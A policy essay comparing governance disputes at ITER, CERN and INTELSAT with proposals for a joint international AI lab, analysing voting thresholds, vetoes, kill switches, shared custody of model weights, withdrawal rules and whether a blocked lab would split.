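Governments can write a second treaty with different rules for the same weapon, but those that leave a shared laboratory or satellite network must do without its equipment or pay for their own. This has mattered in disputes at ITER, a fusion reactor project; CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory; and INTELSAT, which ran a worldwide satellite network. Some proposals for a joint AI lab take CERN or INTELSAT as a model.

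### ITER: two sites with three backers each

In late 2003 the six partners in ITER had a finished design for a reactor meant to show that nuclear fusion can produce energy, but no agreed site. The European Union offered Cadarache in southern France, with support from China and Russia. Japan offered Rokkasho, in the north of its main island, with support from South Korea and the United States. The partners wanted to decide by consensus, so either camp could block the other's site. According to ITER's own history, each camp tried to win over a member of the other, though a 4–2 majority would have been a poor start for a joint project.

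Ministers met near Washington that December and failed to choose a site. The New York Times (2004) reported that the American energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, then called the Japanese site superior, and that the French prime minister, Jean-Pierre Raffarin, threatened to withdraw and proceed alone. The French press saw the American position as a reward for Japan's support over Iraq.

The EU took up the threat in November 2004, when the European Commission (2004) announced that if the six could not agree, the EU would build ITER "in the broadest possible partnership". Ten days later the EU's governments unanimously changed their negotiators' instructions. The summary in Times Higher Education's *ITER* (2004) mentions only the "widest possible international partnership" and does not mention leaving anyone out. Physics Today's *Barring ITER Site Consensus, Europe Will Forge Ahead* (2005) said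 more plainly that without a consensus, the EU would build at Cadarache with whoever chose to join.

The EU could afford to do this. Under one plan under discussion at the time, Europe would pay 58 per cent of the €4.6 billion or so needed for construction, and China and Russia 10 per cent each. That left roughly €1 billion to find, and France, Italy, Spain and Switzerland had offered to pay more. All the partners had the design and nobody had started building, so a breakaway group would not have had to abandon a reactor. But it would have lost the other partners' money and expertise. Achilleas Mitsos, the Commission's head of research, said it would be "a failure if Japan does not participate". Raymond Orbach of the US energy department still backed the Japanese site, but he too thought it essential to keep all six partners together.

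In March 2005 the EU gave Japan until June to reach a deal on ITER, according to AFP's *EU Gives Japan Until June To Reach Deal On Nuclear Project* (2005). The two sides reached one by agreeing on terms for the host and the non-host before they agreed on who would host. Japan had proposed such terms in September 2004, and one of its negotiators complained that the EU would discuss them only on the assumption that Europe would be the host. The final terms, in the Ministerial Meeting for ITER's *The roles of the Host and the non-Host for the ITER Project* (2005), are dated 5 May and do not say which side would be the host. The *Joint Declaration* of 28 June then put ITER at Cadarache and made Japan the non-host. A government that does not know which role it will get has a reason to make both acceptable. By May, Japan may well have expected to lose, but this order let it settle the non-host's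 terms before it conceded.

The host made large concessions to the non-host. The host would pay half the construction cost, while the non-host would pay a tenth, the same as each of the other partners. But the non-host would supply a fifth of the components and a fifth of the staff, with the extra share coming out of the host's. The host also promised to support the non-host's candidate for director-general and to accept voting weights that kept the host from dominating the council. Each of the two would put €339 million into fusion projects on the non-host's territory. If governments later built a demonstration reactor together, the host would back the non-host's bid for it.

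ITER's history describes the European plan to build without Japan as "part threat, part actual prospect" and says it had a sobering effect. This is plausible because after November 2004 Japan could no longer count on a deadlock to keep the reactor out of France. But Japan also wanted the reactor built. Yasuo Shimomura, who led the project's international team, said in Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005) that Japan conceded because further delay would have damaged ITER and fusion research generally. The EU's threat was credible, but the EU still gave Japan substantial compensation to avoid carrying it out.

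The partners, joined by India, then wrote a treaty that makes leaving difficult. Under the Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), no member may give notice of withdrawal in the first ten years, and the host may never withdraw. A member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost. Members must also give one another irrevocable licences to use what they invent in publicly funded fusion research, so a member that left would seem to keep much of the knowledge even though it lost the reactor.

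The same treaty preserves several vetoes. The council needs unanimity to appoint a director-general, set the total budget, change how members share the cost or admit a new member. On most other questions it seeks consensus and, if that fails, takes a vote weighted by members' contributions.

### CERN: an accelerator with too many possible homes

CERN already had a working laboratory near Geneva when its members began to argue about a much larger accelerator. The proposed machine would accelerate protons to 300 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), more than ten times the energy of the existing one.

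Unusually, CERN's original convention, printed in the UK Treaty Series (1960), did not require members to pay for activities beyond a basic list. Members could not take part in an activity they had not helped to pay for. Under the amended text of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), a new programme needs the approval of two-thirds of all members, each with one vote. Each member then tells the council which programmes it will join, including at least one of the basic ones. It pays only for the programmes it has joined and generally has no vote on how the others are run.

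Pestre (1992), in *The difficult decision, taken in the 1960s, to construct a 3-400GeV proton synchrotron*, considers this rule essential to CERN, because it kept one or two reluctant states from blocking a project they disliked. But a government could still refuse to fund a project, and one this expensive would be hard to build without a large contributor.

Nearly everyone assumed the machine would need a new site. Governments expected hosting it to bring prestige and industrial contracts, and nine of them offered a total of 22 sites. When an expert panel graded a shortlist in 1967, every government sent criticisms except France, whose site had come out best.

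In June 1968 Britain, which paid about a quarter of CERN's budget, refused to join the accelerator project. Pestre attributes this to Britain's financial troubles and to politics, including President de Gaulle's veto of British entry into the Common Market. The government overruled its own Science Research Council, which had made the accelerator a top priority. Shirley Williams, an education minister, told Parliament in December that the government would not reconsider (Hansard, 1968).

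Letters in CERN's archive suggest that British diplomats also pressed Germany not to insist on the project. But Britain passed up a better chance to stop the others, which was to withhold ratification of changes to CERN's convention. A second laboratory required these changes, and they could take effect only if every member accepted them. By January 1970 only Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden had yet to ratify, so Britain had evidently accepted the changes.

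The others planned to go ahead with fewer members, and they cut the estimated cost from 1,776 million Swiss francs to 1,335 million, mainly by starting at a lower energy with a single experimental area. By the end of 1969 Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland had said they would take part. The opt-out rule had worked as intended, since Britain's refusal had reduced the project's budget but had not ended the project.

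But five of the six each wanted the accelerator in their own country. Germany announced in December 1969 that it would reconsider its participation if the others did not choose its site, Drensteinfurt. Ministers of the six were due to meet in Geneva at the end of January to decide. Germany asked for a postponement, probably because it had learned that it would lose, and the meeting never took place. Under the convention Germany had one vote like every other member, but it was CERN's largest contributor, and the others were not ready to build without both Germany and Britain.

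John Adams, the British engineer in charge of the project, began looking for a plan that would also bring back the members outside the group of six. In February 1970 he proposed building next to the existing laboratory and using its facilities. By April he had added a deep tunnel, which needed little surface land, and proposed using the old accelerator to feed protons into the new ring. He planned to install only some of the magnets at first, so members could decide later how much energy to pay for.

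In *The European 300 GeV Programme*, Adams explains that his new plan halved the original cost, but only if the ring was built beside the old laboratory. No other site could compete, so the governments no longer needed a new site and had nothing left to fight over. At ITER, where a new site was needed, the winner compensated the loser.

The first version of his plan would have reached only 150 GeV, which the physicists called unacceptable because an American machine near Chicago was due to reach 400 GeV. The designers enlarged the ring to 2.2 kilometres across, enough to match the American machine.

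Britain returned in December 1970, when Margaret Thatcher, education secretary in the new government, announced that it would join. The seven countries now taking part supplied 80 per cent of CERN's budget, but several of them, Britain in particular, wanted every member to join. The council waited until the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden had joined too, and on 19 February 1971 it approved the accelerator with ten of its twelve members taking part. Denmark and Greece stayed out of the programme but remained in CERN. Europhysics News (1976) credited Adams's plan with reuniting the members. The election and the lower price surely helped to bring Britain back, so the redesign probably deserves full credit only for ending the fight over the site.

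### INTELSAT: a duty to consult, and then competitors

The United States was the first to use communications satellites commercially, and it wanted one network for the whole world. Its aims included sharing the costs, keeping its technical lead, and drawing developing countries away from a possible Soviet network (Schwartz 1986, *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit*). European governments wanted the right to build their own networks. In 1964 the two sides put off the question with a temporary agreement under which the American company Comsat managed the joint network.

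Going alone soon became much easier. Engineers had thought a global network might need 20 to 50 satellites in low orbits, with ground stations to track them. In 1965 Early Bird proved that a satellite could work from a much higher orbit, where it keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and appears to stand still. Three such satellites could serve the whole world. The United States still argued for a single network because it would be efficient and help poor countries, but the technology no longer required one.

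The permanent agreement, INTELSAT (1971), made the organisation the owner of the satellites and tied each member's investment to how much it used them. Each government had one vote in an assembly, but the network was run by a board of governors, where votes depended mainly on investment. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the total, a limit that mattered most to the United States, the heaviest user.

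If INTELSAT's board could not agree unanimously, an important decision could pass with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the weighted votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their weight. Suppose one of 20 governors holds 40 per cent of the votes. The other 19 cannot reach two-thirds without that governor, but any 17 governors can still pass the decision, so the largest member needs three allies to block it. To pass a decision by weight, it needs at least three others who together hold about 27 per cent. The United States could therefore have great influence without a veto of its own.

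Article XIV, not these voting rules, covered members who wanted to build separate networks. JAXA's *Article XIV*, a page from Japan's space agency, gives the text, which sets out a duty to consult. A member planning its own international public service had to bring the plan to the assembly. The assembly considered whether the new satellites would interfere with INTELSAT's, cause INTELSAT "significant economic harm" or hinder direct links among its members. It had six months to reply and could only make recommendations. Domestic networks faced only the technical test for interference, and the agreement did not apply to networks used solely for national security.

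No INTELSAT member could legally stop another from building a separate network, and several built one. European and Arab governments set up regional networks, Eutelsat and Arabsat, while remaining in INTELSAT. By 1984 five American companies had applied to offer services across the Atlantic or to Latin America. The American government had argued for a single network for two decades, but that November President Reagan decided that the national interest required separate international systems. American regulators conditionally approved them in July 1985.

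To limit the damage, the American government allowed private networks to sell or lease capacity for companies' internal communications and for television, but barred them from connecting to the public telephone system, which would stay with INTELSAT. Officials conceded in the regulators' order, reproduced by JAXA, that no such restriction could be "air-tight".

INTELSAT's members gradually set up parallel systems as satellites became more practical and large users wanted services designed for them. No single blocked vote caused the change. The duty to consult gave INTELSAT a warning and some influence over the terms, but it could not preserve the single network.

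INTELSAT's later history shows that joint ownership can be worth little without control. Its members eventually transferred most of its assets to a private company and kept a small treaty organisation, ITSO, to protect their interests. ITSO's director-general wrote in *DG Contribution on WG Recommendations* (2026) that the organisation still needed a funding agreement with SES, the company that now runs the satellites. ITSO's member states also jointly hold rights to certain orbital positions, but ITSO (2026) reports that they have lost several in recent years. In the latest case, the national authority that managed the registration asked to cancel it four days before a rule meant to protect such positions took effect.

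### How far three cases go

ITER and CERN show that a blocked joint venture can recover after ministers fail to agree. They also suggest that members who could go ahead with fewer partners may concede a lot to keep the others. The EU gave away contracts, staff posts and money when it could probably have built ITER with China and Russia. At CERN, seven members with 80 per cent of the budget waited two months for three more. By the exit test, both groups could have kept much of the value by going ahead without the others, but they thought the missing share was worth the concessions and the delay.

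It is much harder to explain why INTELSAT acquired competitors while ITER and CERN did not. INTELSAT had 114 members, according to Rein and Frank's *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*, while ITER had six during its dispute and CERN had twelve at the end of its own. INTELSAT also sold a service that companies could hope to profit from, and its founding agreement expressly provided for separate networks. Any of these differences could explain the result, and three cases are too few to separate their effects.

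The three ventures are also not a fair sample, because all of them lasted long enough to leave treaties and official histories, and a project that collapsed in its first serious dispute would be easier to overlook. ELDO, Europe's rocket organisation of the 1960s, would be a useful comparison because, according to Pestre, its members had adopted more restrictive voting rules than CERN's.

The disputes at ITER and CERN were mainly about where to build a machine that most members wanted. Governments can compensate a country that loses the site with jobs and contracts, or find a cheaper site. They would have less to trade if they disagreed about whether a machine was safe enough to switch on. The members of ITER and CERN also had time to negotiate. ITER's partners took 18 months to choose a site and CERN's members took about a decade to approve their accelerator, and both machines were still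 worth building afterwards.

Members of these ventures also could take little with them if they left. A country that left CERN could not take the accelerator, and a group that left ITER would have had to build its own reactor. A member that left a joint AI lab, however, might be able to take a copy of the model weights.

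## What do proposals for a joint AI lab say about votes, vetoes and leaving?

Seven European governments and the European Commission launched a joint AI lab, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), on 2 December 2026, according to the French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). The seven countries are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. Other joint AI labs still seem to be only proposals. Some of their designers have specified how many votes each member would have, but they have written less about what happens when a vote fails or a member wants to leave.

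EFAI is planned as a non-profit lab based on open science, for research that is too long-term for investors and needs too much computing power for universities. It starts with more than €1 billion. Companies including Schwarz Digits and AMD have promised €800 million over five years, and the governments plan to provide 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. That equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. The lab should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

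This is modest for a lab meant to work on frontier AI. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a plan from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, estimates that a European lab would need €30–35 billion in its first three years. EFAI also needs approval for its legal form, a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, which the Commission has promised to help approve quickly. Its members' voting rights and their freedom to leave will depend on the consortium's rules.

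Two other ventures come close to being joint labs. In November 2026 Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden joined France in setting up an international AI defence centre to share best practices and develop practical solutions, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France* (2026). The Trillion Parameter Consortium develops very large models for science, and *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* gives it as an example of working cooperation. But it brings together supercomputing centres and research laboratories, so governments do not run it jointly.

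### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

Many proposals borrow CERN's name, and critics object that people use it to mean several different things. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, largely concedes this. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he lists what his own definition leaves open, including the project's goals, its members, how they make decisions, and whether it replaces private AI development or works alongside it. He writes that different choices "may lead to very different outcomes", and he was not sure he wanted to keep using the term.

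The proposals support his point. Brundage proposes a single civilian project in which companies and countries would eventually build AI well beyond human intelligence. Petropoulos and colleagues want a lab that makes AI Europeans can trust and helps Europe's technology industry catch up. Others use "CERN for AI" to mean an institute that would do only safety research. A government could support a safety institute but refuse to give other countries a vote on deploying its most powerful AI. General enthusiasm for a "CERN for AI" is therefore weak evidence that governments would accept any particular voting rule.

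The philosopher William MacAskill prefers INTELSAT as a model. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Other countries, including China, could join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join.

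MacAskill published the plan as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant about having such a project at all, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make their systems safe.

Other authors would choose different members. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose a partnership without the United States or China, for countries that have AI talent and computers but cannot keep up with those two on their own. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the United States and China to jointly back one lab. If the two countries had equal votes, either could block any decision, whatever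 majority the rules required.

### Who could block a decision

Under the Forethought plan, votes would depend on equity in the project. The United States would get 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", mainly those that do not train frontier models without the project's permission. Later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies could buy equity too, but it would carry no votes.

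Most questions would need only a simple majority of the votes, which the United States would hold by itself. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These include which company to hire to build the AI, what limits to put on the goals and values it is given, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and whether to amend the treaty.

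If the project had issued all its equity and every share carried a vote, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. No major decision could pass without its support, but it would need another 14.7 per cent to pass one. Six of the nine founders would also have to agree, so any four could block a decision. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 per cent equally, four of them could do this with 7.5 per cent of the votes. With that split, the United States would need all eight to pass a major decision if no country outside the founding group voted with it.

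The table assumes that the two-thirds threshold counts only voting shares. Its figures change if companies buy some of the equity, because their shares have no votes. They would also change if the share reserved for countries in good standing had no votes. That seems likely for countries that have not joined, since MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

| Who has votes | American share of the votes | Could it reach two-thirds alone? |
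|---|---|---|
| Governments hold all the equity, and all of it carries votes | 52.0% | No |
| Companies hold the 23 per cent on sale | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders have votes | 77.6% | Yes |

The last row could describe the early years, because the project would sell equity in stages. In the last two cases, only the requirement that six founders agree would stop the United States from making major decisions alone. But MacAskill left that requirement out of the draft treaty in his appendix. Under that draft, the United States could then amend the treaty without anyone else's vote. This looks like an oversight, because he says elsewhere that he wants meaningful limits on American power over the most important decisions.

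Even with the founders' condition, the plan gives the United States a veto of its own, which it did not have in INTELSAT. MacAskill defends the veto as a concession needed to get the United States to join. He thinks that otherwise the United States would most likely dominate AI without any partners to restrain it.

A blocked vote would stop some of the lab's work but not all. Training a new model is not on MacAskill's list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently approve larger and larger training runs while four other founders held up deployment. But at the start, the members would need a two-thirds vote to choose a company and agree on a responsible scaling policy, which sets the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. If they could not agree on a company, the lab might never train anything. Enforcing the project's agreements is also a major decision, so the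 United States could veto enforcement against itself.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose a less exact system for their European lab. The members would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada as likely founders from outside it. Each would send one political representative to a board, which would have to approve each one by a supermajority. Votes could depend partly on how much a country had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Admitting new members could also require a supermajority of the founders. The founders would negotiate the exact threshold, so nobody can yet work out which countries could block a decision.

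They also suggest giving the European Commission a seat on the board so that it could break ties. This would help with ordinary decisions but not with those that need a supermajority, which an evenly divided board could not reach. Their stronger protection against deadlock is to have an executive director run the lab from day to day. The representatives would vote only on high-level matters, such as replacing the director or approving a large increase in scale, but those are the matters governments are most likely to disagree about.

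Abecassis and colleagues want to avoid the slow consensus processes that have held up some earlier ventures. They recommend oversight by member states and considerable freedom for the lab's leaders, but they give no voting rule because they want to leave that choice to the founders. This is understandable in a memo meant to persuade governments that a lab is possible, but it puts off a hard part of the negotiation, since governments can decide faster only if some of them give up the power to block decisions they dislike.

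In *A Joint International AI Lab*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) use biosafety level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, as precedents for both operating procedures and decision-making. The comparison suits a lab whose main task is to contain something dangerous. It seems less helpful for deciding how much say each government should have, because the members of an AI lab would also be competing for economic and military advantage.

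### Kill switches and divided weights

MacAskill worries that the American government might take over the datacentres once the project had built AGI. To restrain the United States by more than votes, the Forethought plan would put half the computing power there and half in other founding countries, and fit the datacentres with kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use.

If each leader could act alone, as seems to be the idea, the switches would give every founder a much stronger veto than its vote does. New Zealand would need three other founders to block the deployment of a model, but it could shut down the computers by itself, even if the United States had vetoed enforcement. However, a government that objected to only one use of a model would have to accept that use or turn off the whole lab.

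MacAskill concedes in the Forethought newsletter that the United States might well refuse this arrangement. He offers a milder version, suggested by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed share of the GPUs and can destroy its own at any time if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. If the eight smaller founders owned equal parts of the half outside the United States, each could destroy about 6 per cent of the lab's computing power, and all eight together could destroy half. A single small founder could no longer close the lab, and could damage it only by sacrificing its own investment.

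The other safeguard is meant to stop any one country from taking the model for itself. The lab would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill suggests a technique called Shamir's secret sharing. In practice, the lab would probably encrypt the weights with a short key and divide the key among the founders.

The method uses geometry. Suppose the key is 7 and any two people should be able to recover it together. The lab would draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and give each person a different point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. A person with only one point learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. To require six people, the lab would use a fifth-degree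 curve, which takes six points to determine.

With nine founders and a threshold of six, any four could prevent decryption by withholding their parts, the same number that can block a major decision. But the United States would have no special position, because it would need five others to decrypt the weights and any six others could decrypt them without it. The American government might object to this as strongly as to the kill switches, since it would have a veto in votes on everything else.

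Dividing the key protects stored weights better than weights in use. The weights must be on the chips in readable form whenever the model runs, so the host of a datacentre might still be able to copy them. This is one reason the plan also calls for very strong security throughout the project.

Other proposals handle the model weights differently. Petropoulos and colleagues would license unpublished models to trusted companies, which would run them for customers. Full members would have access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would be limited to less sensitive work. Abecassis and colleagues let the founders decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them, but assume licensing for illustration. They argue that differing interests would make it harder for a lab with several members to withhold its technology from the world. But if releasing a model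 required a supermajority, those same differences could prevent its release.

Brundage proposes that the coalition build secure datacentres before it combines its work on more capable AI. Nobody could remove model weights from them without "a highly visible series of decisions with many people involved". He also suggests testing whether the project could divide up its knowledge of how to train models, so that a leaker or a defector could reveal only part of it. He acknowledges that if this goes too far and staff know little about each other's work, the lab may find it hard to win outsiders' trust.

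### Whether members could build elsewhere

The Forethought plan would be much stricter than INTELSAT's duty to consult, because members would agree to stop all frontier training runs outside the project. MacAskill wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable.

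The draft treaty is looser than the summary of the plan suggests. A member could still train a model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) if the project approved and the member accepted oversight to verify that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The project could change the threshold as the technology developed. Neither approving a training run nor changing the threshold is on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently do both alone. It could then let its own companies train such models outside the project and refuse the same permission to Britain or Japan.

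Non-member countries would also have reasons to follow the ban. Those in good standing would receive some of the equity, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The rest would lose all AI-related trade with members, which is a broader version of the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

The ban would also change the founders' bargaining power. MacAskill suggests that the smaller democracies form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States, and that they could threaten to build their own AGI, an "Airbus for AGI", if the Americans refused reasonable terms. Once they joined, the ban would rule this out. Their threat would be strongest during the negotiations, so they would have good reason to settle the voting and exit terms before signing.

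The other plans seem less restrictive. Abecassis and colleagues propose no ban on outside development and expect companies in member countries to adapt the shared models and build products on them. The governments behind EFAI say that Europe must also keep supporting its existing AI companies. Brundage relies heavily on the joint project being so far ahead that a small rival could not catch up even if it ignored safety. His general definition leaves open how far the project would absorb other AI development.

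### How a member leaves, or is made to leave

The Forethought draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A government that wanted to leave a joint lab would surely argue that an exception applied, and the other members might disagree.

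Even if everyone accepted that a member could leave, the draft would not settle whether that member kept its equity, who controlled the datacentres on its territory, or whether it could start training frontier models again. A founder that left would also still have its part of the key. The remaining eight founders would find it harder to make major decisions, because two-thirds of eight, rounded up, is still six, so three founders could block a decision instead of four.

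MacAskill's proposed treaty would be temporary, as INTELSAT's first agreement was. Members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This gives unhappy members something to wait for. But the draft does not provide for what happens if they fail to agree on a replacement, and by then the lab might own the most powerful technology in the world.

Petropoulos and colleagues come closest to proposing a normal exit rule. They suggest taking inspiration from CERN, whose members commit to funding it for at least seven years and may then withdraw. They want to secure the lab's income because it would have to replace its AI chips about every four years. A long commitment would also discourage members from threatening to leave whenever they lost a vote.

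They also propose the most direct response to a member that blocks decisions, which is to punish it. A member that deliberately obstructed the lab's mission could lose its vote for a time, then its access to sensitive technology, and finally its membership. They cite Russia's veto at the UN as an example of what happens without such rules. But it would be difficult to tell obstruction from honest opposition. A government that repeatedly voted against releasing a model because it thought the model was unsafe would be doing what the board exists to do, but impatient partners could accuse it of sabotage. A large investor might also have enough votes to block its own punishment, unless the rules barred it from voting on its own case.

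Their plan could also help before a dispute got that far, because members would agree in advance on which developments in AI should lead to new checks on the lab and what those checks would be, such as extra oversight before a very risky release. They would negotiate these rules before anyone knew which country would benefit from a particular decision, much as the EU and Japan settled the terms for ITER's host and non-host before agreeing on the site.

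Abecassis and colleagues set no terms for leaving. They propose a few core facilities and a network of computers in different countries, and cite a Franco-British project in which national computing centres train models together while each keeps control of its own data and machines. A country would still have its datacentre and trained staff if it left such a network or the partnership failed. It might not have the right to use the shared models, because the founders would still have to decide who could license them.

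## Would a blocked joint AI lab split?

A joint AI lab is more likely to split when most members want to train a model and a few object than when most want to stop training and one refuses. A majority that wants to train may be able to carry on elsewhere with much the same computers and model, though in late 2026 it would probably need the United States among those leaving. A majority that wants to stop the training will not achieve that by leaving. No joint lab has faced either dispute yet, so this argument rests on proposed rules and on who owns what.

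### When most members want to stop

Suppose nine of ten members think a model is becoming dangerous and want to pause its training, but the lab decides by consensus and the tenth refuses. In the exit test (leave if f × V − c > w), V is now the value of a real pause, and f is the share of that value the nine could get by leaving. If they leave and the tenth keeps training, there is no pause, so f is close to zero. The nine also lose their votes and can no longer see the work.

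It rises if the nine control something the training needs. If half the lab's chips are on their territory and the nine switch those chips off, a run with 100 days left will take about 200 days unless the blocker finds chips elsewhere. The nine could also recall their engineers. These measures delay the training and may persuade the blocker to negotiate, but the nine could take most of them without leaving the lab.

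Any pause by the lab is worth less if outside developers can catch up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced a halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These figures are rough, and they come from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence.

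Smaller countries would achieve less. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an unnamed policy adviser at a June 2026 meeting in Ottawa, who said "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development. The adviser said Canada lacked the chips to give such a call any effect and needed a coalition.

### When most members want to go on

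Suppose the lab has paused, seven members want to resume, and three can stop them. To resume on their own, the seven need only computers, a copy of the weights and people who know how to use them. Unlike the landmine coalition, which needed Russia to change what it did at home, they don't need the other three to change what they do at home. If the seven have the computers, weights and people, f may be close to 1.

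The exit test counts only what the leavers gain. The three who thought the training was dangerous would still be exposed to the danger but would no longer have a vote on it. A split could therefore benefit the seven leavers but make the ten worse off in total.

### Ten members and a pause

A lab that takes safety seriously might let any three of its ten members pause training and require eight votes to resume. This protects a minority that notices a problem first, but it also means that seven members who want to resume can't.

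More generally, if a pause takes p votes, as many as p − 1 members can want one and not get it. If resuming takes r votes, as many as r − 1 members can be stuck in a pause they oppose. When pausing takes three votes and resuming takes eight, those numbers are two and seven. If pausing needed consensus, nine members could think a training run unsafe and be unable to pause it. Making pauses easy therefore shifts the blockage from members who want to stop to members who want to go on, and the second group has more reason to leave.

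Whether it does leave depends on which seven members it contains. Suppose the lab has 100 units of computing power, of which member A hosts 50, B 15, C 14, and the other seven members 3 each. As in the earlier examples, let V be 10, c be 1 and w be 2. Assume also that leavers can copy the weights and that f equals their share of the computing power.

| Members insisting on the pause | Computers held by the other seven | Value of leaving | Better than staying (2)? |
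|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 21 | 1.1 | No |
| A and two small members | 44 | 3.4 | Yes |
| Three small members | 91 | 8.1 | Yes |

The vote is seven to three in every row. In the first row, the seven have enough votes but lack the machines, so they wait. In the last row, the objectors have a formal veto but almost no means of enforcing it.

Treating f as a simple share probably overstates what groups with few computers could do, because a frontier training run may need a great many at once. If it needs at least half of the lab's computers, the outcome would depend almost entirely on A's vote, because the seven could leave and resume only if A were one of them. A is among the three objectors in 36 of the 120 ways to choose them, so the pause would hold in those 36 cases and the seven could resume in the other 84.

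### Who could go alone in late 2026

The United States is the obvious candidate for A. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, forecasts that five American companies will spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. It also cites South Korean government figures showing that 59 of the notable AI models released in 2025 came from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. If the United States left a joint lab, it would still have its own companies and most of their computers.

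China could also continue alone, though from further behind. American private investment in AI in 2025 was more than 23 times China's reported $12.4 billion, but China's figure leaves out much of the state-directed money. Only some of the proposals would include China as a member.

The countries that Brookings calls middle powers, such as Germany, Japan, South Korea and Canada, could not match either at the frontier. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven large AI computing centres. Including private money, the plan totals about €30 billion, or roughly 5 per cent of what the five American companies may spend this year. Brookings does not expect the first centres to operate until about mid-2028. Japan's Noetra project, which is building models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would still depend on an American supplier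 and American export rules.

In June 2026 the American government issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A joint lab with half its computers in the United States would be exposed to similar orders, regardless of its treaty's terms.

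A joint lab could change who is able to leave. If the smaller founders in the Forethought plan left and kept the half of the computers they host, they would start with far more computing power than they could have built separately. But they would need replacement chips within a few years, which Washington could refuse to license. The risk of such a departure gives the American government a reason to resist spreading the computers among the founders.

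### What the middle powers could withhold

The United States would not be fully independent either. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, as well as optics, wafers and the fast memory that AI chips need. According to Forethought, the smaller founders could make the United States accept a joint project by refusing to supply chips or lithography machines, supplying China instead, or closing their markets to American AI products.

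These threats suit a long negotiation better than a sudden dispute over a training run. If a country stops exporting lithography machines, fewer chips will be made later, but the chips already in American datacentres will keep working. If a majority wanted to pause a run due to finish in three months, an embargo would do little to stop the run.

The United States could also retaliate. Brookings suggests it might attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use its security relationships to discourage a rival project. American rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that other countries build with American technology. Brookings advises the middle powers not to use their place in the supply chain as leverage, since this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. That seems right for ordinary commercial disputes, but a government that thought a training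 run might kill its citizens would weigh the risk of retaliation differently. MacAskill's argument depends on governments becoming that alarmed.

### Pax Silica and the alliances without Washington

The coalition that governments have joined so far is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. It began in December 2025 and had 24 signatories by September 2026. France at first opposed joining, but the European Union signed in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

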